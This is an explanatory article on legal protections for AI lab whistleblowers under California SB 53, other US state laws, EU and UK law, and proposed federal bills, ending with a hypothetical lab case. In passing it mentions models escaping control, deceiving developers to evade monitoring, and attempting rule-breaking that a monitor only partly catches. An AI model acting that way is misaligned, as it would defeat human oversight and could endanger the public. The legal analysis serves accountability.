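The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, includes protections specifically for AI companies' staff. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

The strongest protection goes only to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A safety evaluator clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon probably doesn't. An earlier version of the bill covered employees and contractors of large developers, according to an analysis by the California State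 Assembly. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group.

The narrower definition may prevent some poorly informed reports, but it also excludes people who could see a problem early. Pretraining staff may notice that a new model is far more capable than expected before any evaluator has tested it.

Other employees have to rely on an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a superior, but not one who reports a danger without suspecting that a law has been broken.

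### What a report must contain and who may receive it

One of the two grounds for protecting a covered employee under SB 53 is reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

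The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm than that. An employee who had warned about it under this rule would have needed good reason to think that escaping models could do much worse. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would easily meet the requirement on the size of the harm, but would find it harder to show that the danger was specific. A general fear of the race between labs probably fails this test. A report that the company's monitor misses half of a model's attempts to attack outside systems, and that a larger training run starts on Monday, has a much better chance of passing.

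The other ground is a breach of SB 53 itself, which doesn't require the employee to predict any casualties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made reasonably and in good faith. Sayidali and colleagues omit this ground when they write that the law protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

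Under this second ground, a complaint about pace can become a report of illegality. If a company promises in its framework to stop training when safeguards fall behind, but continues anyway, an employee can report the broken promise. However, the company writes the framework itself, and the more vaguely it words a promise, the harder that promise is to break.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports concerns to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not list journalists, social media or outside evaluators such as METR. If the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October did share confidential material with an outside safety organisation, SB 53 would probably not protect that disclosure, though it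 might protect concerns they had raised with their managers.

The list also omits the California Office of Emergency Services, although members of the public can report critical safety incidents to it. SB 53 might not protect an employee who reported a danger to that office rather than to the Attorney General.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send the employee who reported a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

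Companies must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending a yearly notice that employees acknowledge. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) counted these notices among the law's useful features.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The company's burden matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. If a lab fired an evaluator a week after they went to the Attorney General, and said it did so because they mishandled a file, it would have to produce good evidence that the file was the reason.

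A court can also stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other staff from speaking out. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to breaches such as failing to report an incident or to follow a safety framework, but not to retaliation.

Legal protection can depend heavily on the subject of the warning. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden of proof would have helped her, but harm to children from a chatbot is unlikely to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

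### How California has used the law so far

No lawsuit or penalty under the whistleblower provisions had attracted wide attention by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how often staff have used them, because reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised annual figures, according to the National Law Review. The figures will cover reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, but not complaints that stay inside a company.

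California is still working out other parts of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) said the choices ahead include how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident information. In an undated note, the lawyers Gray and Noveroske said the Office of Emergency Services was taking incident reports through the contact details on its website until it released an official system.

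AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's frontier AI law with those passed in New York and Illinois. But New York's general whistleblower law may be more useful to a worried employee there. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one has broken the law. It has no 50-casualty threshold, and it covers former employees and individual contractors. A pretraining researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

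### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Companies and authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employer then penalizes the person, it has to prove that it did so for another reason.

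The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Staff can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the Office can reply through a secure inbox. People in San Francisco can also use the tool, but European law is unlikely to help them if a Californian employer fires them for doing so.

A complaint about pace fits the European rules somewhat better than the Californian ones. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety or society. An employee could argue that a company breaks this rule if it trains new models faster than it can assess them, but would still need evidence about particular models or tests.

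The directive also protects people who go public after an authority has failed to act in time, or who do so immediately because they reasonably believe that a breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The worst harms people fear from AI would fit that description, but the person must still be revealing a breach.

The UK is no longer bound by the directive, so staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996. It protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show, among other things, a crime, a breach of a legal duty, or that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger doesn't have to be illegal or catastrophic. Workers can go to their employer or an official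 regulator or, under stricter conditions, to the press. A contract can't take these rights away.

British tribunals look for facts in a disclosure, so "this company is reckless" would probably fail without supporting detail. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about breaches of legal duty, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A 10% chance of disaster is well below that threshold, although a worker could argue that anyone facing a 10% chance of death is already in danger.

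UK law may also protect the opinion itself, because employers can't discriminate against staff for their philosophical beliefs. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), an appeal tribunal accepted that a belief in man-made climate change could qualify. A DeepMind researcher might argue the same for a belief that advanced AI is dangerous, but even a protected belief wouldn't entitle them to publish company secrets.

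### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill covers disclosures about two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let a foreign entity acquire the technology, for example by theft. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

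The provision on danger would fill much of the gap in existing law. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have applied the same standard to government employees for decades without requiring them to wait for a catastrophe. An employee could report that a company was ignoring a dangerous test result, even if no rule required the company to act. But someone who only thought the whole industry should slow down would still struggle to show a specific danger.

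The bill would also protect more people than SB 53. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* says it covers former employees and independent contractors. However, AIWI, the whistleblower charity, warned that it could still exclude evaluators hired to test frontier models and employees reporting breaches of state AI laws. Evaluators may be hard to cover because many are employed by a separate company, not the lab. AIWI (2026) also proposed amendments to protect public disclosure when other reporting had failed or would be futile, or when the danger was serious and imminent.

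Congress has made little progress on the bill. Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed the Senate version still in committee in June 2026, with only one of the committee's 23 members co-sponsoring it. Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no action on the House version between its introduction and May 2026. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January.

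Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route in June 2026 by proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. It is unclear whether the final version will include the amendment. A separate bill on whistleblowers at federal contractors was on the House floor schedule on November 30, according to Newsroom America. Existing law lets employees of companies with federal contracts tell certain officials about a substantial and specific danger. Some AI labs have such contracts, but it is less certain that a danger unrelated to the government's work would count.

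### Whistleblowers in the newer AI bills

Two of the most prominent AI safety bills of 2026 differed in whether they protected whistleblowers. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June, had a section on protecting them. The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's main safety rules in July but had no such section, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, pointed out. An employee could have reported an incident through the bill's confidential government channel, but the bill would not have stopped the company from firing them for doing so.

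That version would also have overridden SB 53's rules on transparency and incident reporting. Even if the state's whistleblower protections had survived, covered employees might have had far fewer breaches to report under them. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three leading bills in December would override stronger state laws.

Those three are a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues do not mention whistleblower protection in describing them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announces the SAFE AI outline, promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and more transparency, but doesn't mention whistleblower protection either. The full texts may contain such protections, but the sponsors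 have not promoted them. A broader bill from Representative Ted Lieu would protect people who report AI safety risks, according to *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*.

Safety campaigners have also treated the subject as secondary. In a joint letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act. But they left whistleblower protection out of their minimum demands and listed it among other measures that deserved attention.

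The SAFE AI Act could still help staff who worry about speed. It would let a federal agency require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds. If a lab exceeded those bounds, an employee who complained that it was moving too fast would be reporting a violation. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Does it cover a public post? |
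|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger of a catastrophe, or a breach of SB 53 | No |
| California section 1102.5 | All employees | A breach of the law | No |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger | No |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors and others with work-related information | A breach of the AI Act | Under some conditions |
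| UK Employment Rights Act | Employees and other workers | Several kinds of wrongdoing, or danger to health or safety | Under strict conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a serious danger | No |

### Other laws on public speech

Most private-sector employment in the US is at will, so a company can dismiss someone for any reason that the law does not forbid. The First Amendment restricts only the government, so it does not stop a private company from firing an employee for a post. A researcher who speaks out publicly therefore needs a specific law that makes the dismissal illegal.

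The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. Signing a petition with colleagues is collective action, and one employee's post can count if it tries to get colleagues to act together. But the subject must have a reasonably close connection to the signers' jobs. Staff who objected to 80-hour weeks before each model launch would have a good claim. *Pacing the Frontier* was about government policy and public safety, which makes the connection weaker. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. The act excludes supervisors, managers who help set company policy, and independent contractors, so the senior scientists whose warnings attract the most attention usually can't use it.

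Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code forbid employers to control employees' political activities or to threaten them with dismissal over those activities. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as supporting a candidate. An employee who urges Congress to limit training runs is probably promoting a cause. One who writes only that their managers are reckless has a weaker case, even though the opinion behind both statements may be the same.

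None of this allows staff to publish confidential results. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists, and it may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. However, SB 53 separately stops a developer from using a contract to block reports by its covered employees.

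Securities law matters more as labs sell shares to the public. A company is liable to investors for material false statements in its share-sale documents, and courts can attribute an officer's public remarks to the company when the officer speaks as part of the job. Labelling the remarks as personal makes this less likely but does not rule it out. An honest opinion is not unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts that undercut it.

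The rules are especially strict around a stock market listing, when regulators may treat publicity as an improper attempt to sell shares. In 2004 Google had to add a Playboy interview with its founders to its share-sale documents. Executives therefore have a legal reason to be careful about what they say when public interest in their company is greatest.

Securities law can also help employees. Companies may not stop anyone from contacting the Securities and Exchange Commission about a possible violation. Once a company is listed, the law also protects employees from retaliation if they report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor or a federal agency. This could protect a safety researcher at Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, if they reasonably believed that the company had lied to investors about its safeguards. Thinking that Anthropic was taking too much risk would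 not be enough, especially since the company warned investors of that risk in its filing.

### Four speakers at one company

Suppose Tarn AI, the invented lab, is a large developer in San Francisco about to list its shares. In its safety framework, the company promises not to start a larger training run unless its monitor catches at least 90% of a model's attempts to break the rules. In the latest test, the monitor caught 62%. A manager leaves the result out of the published safety report, and the company starts the larger run.

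**The safety evaluator** who ran the test has the best protection. They are a covered employee, and the result suggests that Tarn has broken its framework and perhaps misled the public. They can use the anonymous channel or write to the Attorney General, and Tarn can't enforce a contract that forbids either. If only three people have seen the result, Tarn may soon work out who reported it. If Tarn fires the evaluator and the report contributed to the decision, the company must prove that it would have fired them anyway. If the evaluator sends the same result to a newspaper, SB 53 doesn't protect that disclosure, and Tarn can sue them for revealing its secrets. In Dublin or London, they might be able to go to the press lawfully if the authorities had ignored them.

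**The pretraining researcher** has not seen the test but posts that Tarn's pace is reckless. SB 53 does not protect the researcher, because the researcher is probably not a covered employee, the public is not a permitted recipient, and the post identifies no specific danger. The federal bill would not change that. The researcher would have a somewhat better case if they had called on Congress to limit training, or had organised colleagues over their own working conditions. Adding Tarn's private results would make the post more convincing, but it would also make it much easier for Tarn to punish the researcher. If the researcher later learned about the 62%, section 1102.5 would protect a report to the Attorney General that Tarn had broken SB 53.

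**The contractor** helped run the test and knows as much as the evaluator. SB 53 covers only employees, and Tarn can end the contract early or decline to renew it. The contractor's best argument may be that they are legally an employee. For most purposes, California presumes a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business, and testing AI models is a normal part of an AI lab's business. The EU directive would cover a contractor working in the EU, and New York's law would cover one working alone in that state. The proposed federal act would probably cover an individual contractor, but perhaps not someone employed by a separate testing company.

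**The chief scientist** publishes an essay on Tarn's website saying no lab can safely keep up its present speed. They may be a covered employee under SB 53 if their job includes managing catastrophic risk, but an essay is not a report to any of the people the law lists. The labour law on collective action does not cover them either, because they are a manager. California's rule on political activity might protect a call for legislation.

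The essay could also create legal problems for Tarn. If the chief scientist writes that Tarn's monitoring is reliable while knowing about the 62%, the company may have broken SB 53's rule against misleading statements, and investors could cite the essay in a lawsuit. If the chief scientist writes that it is unreliable, investors will compare that with the share-sale documents. Tarn's lawyers therefore have good reason to read the essay before it is published, and any cautious wording may come from them rather than from the chief scientist.
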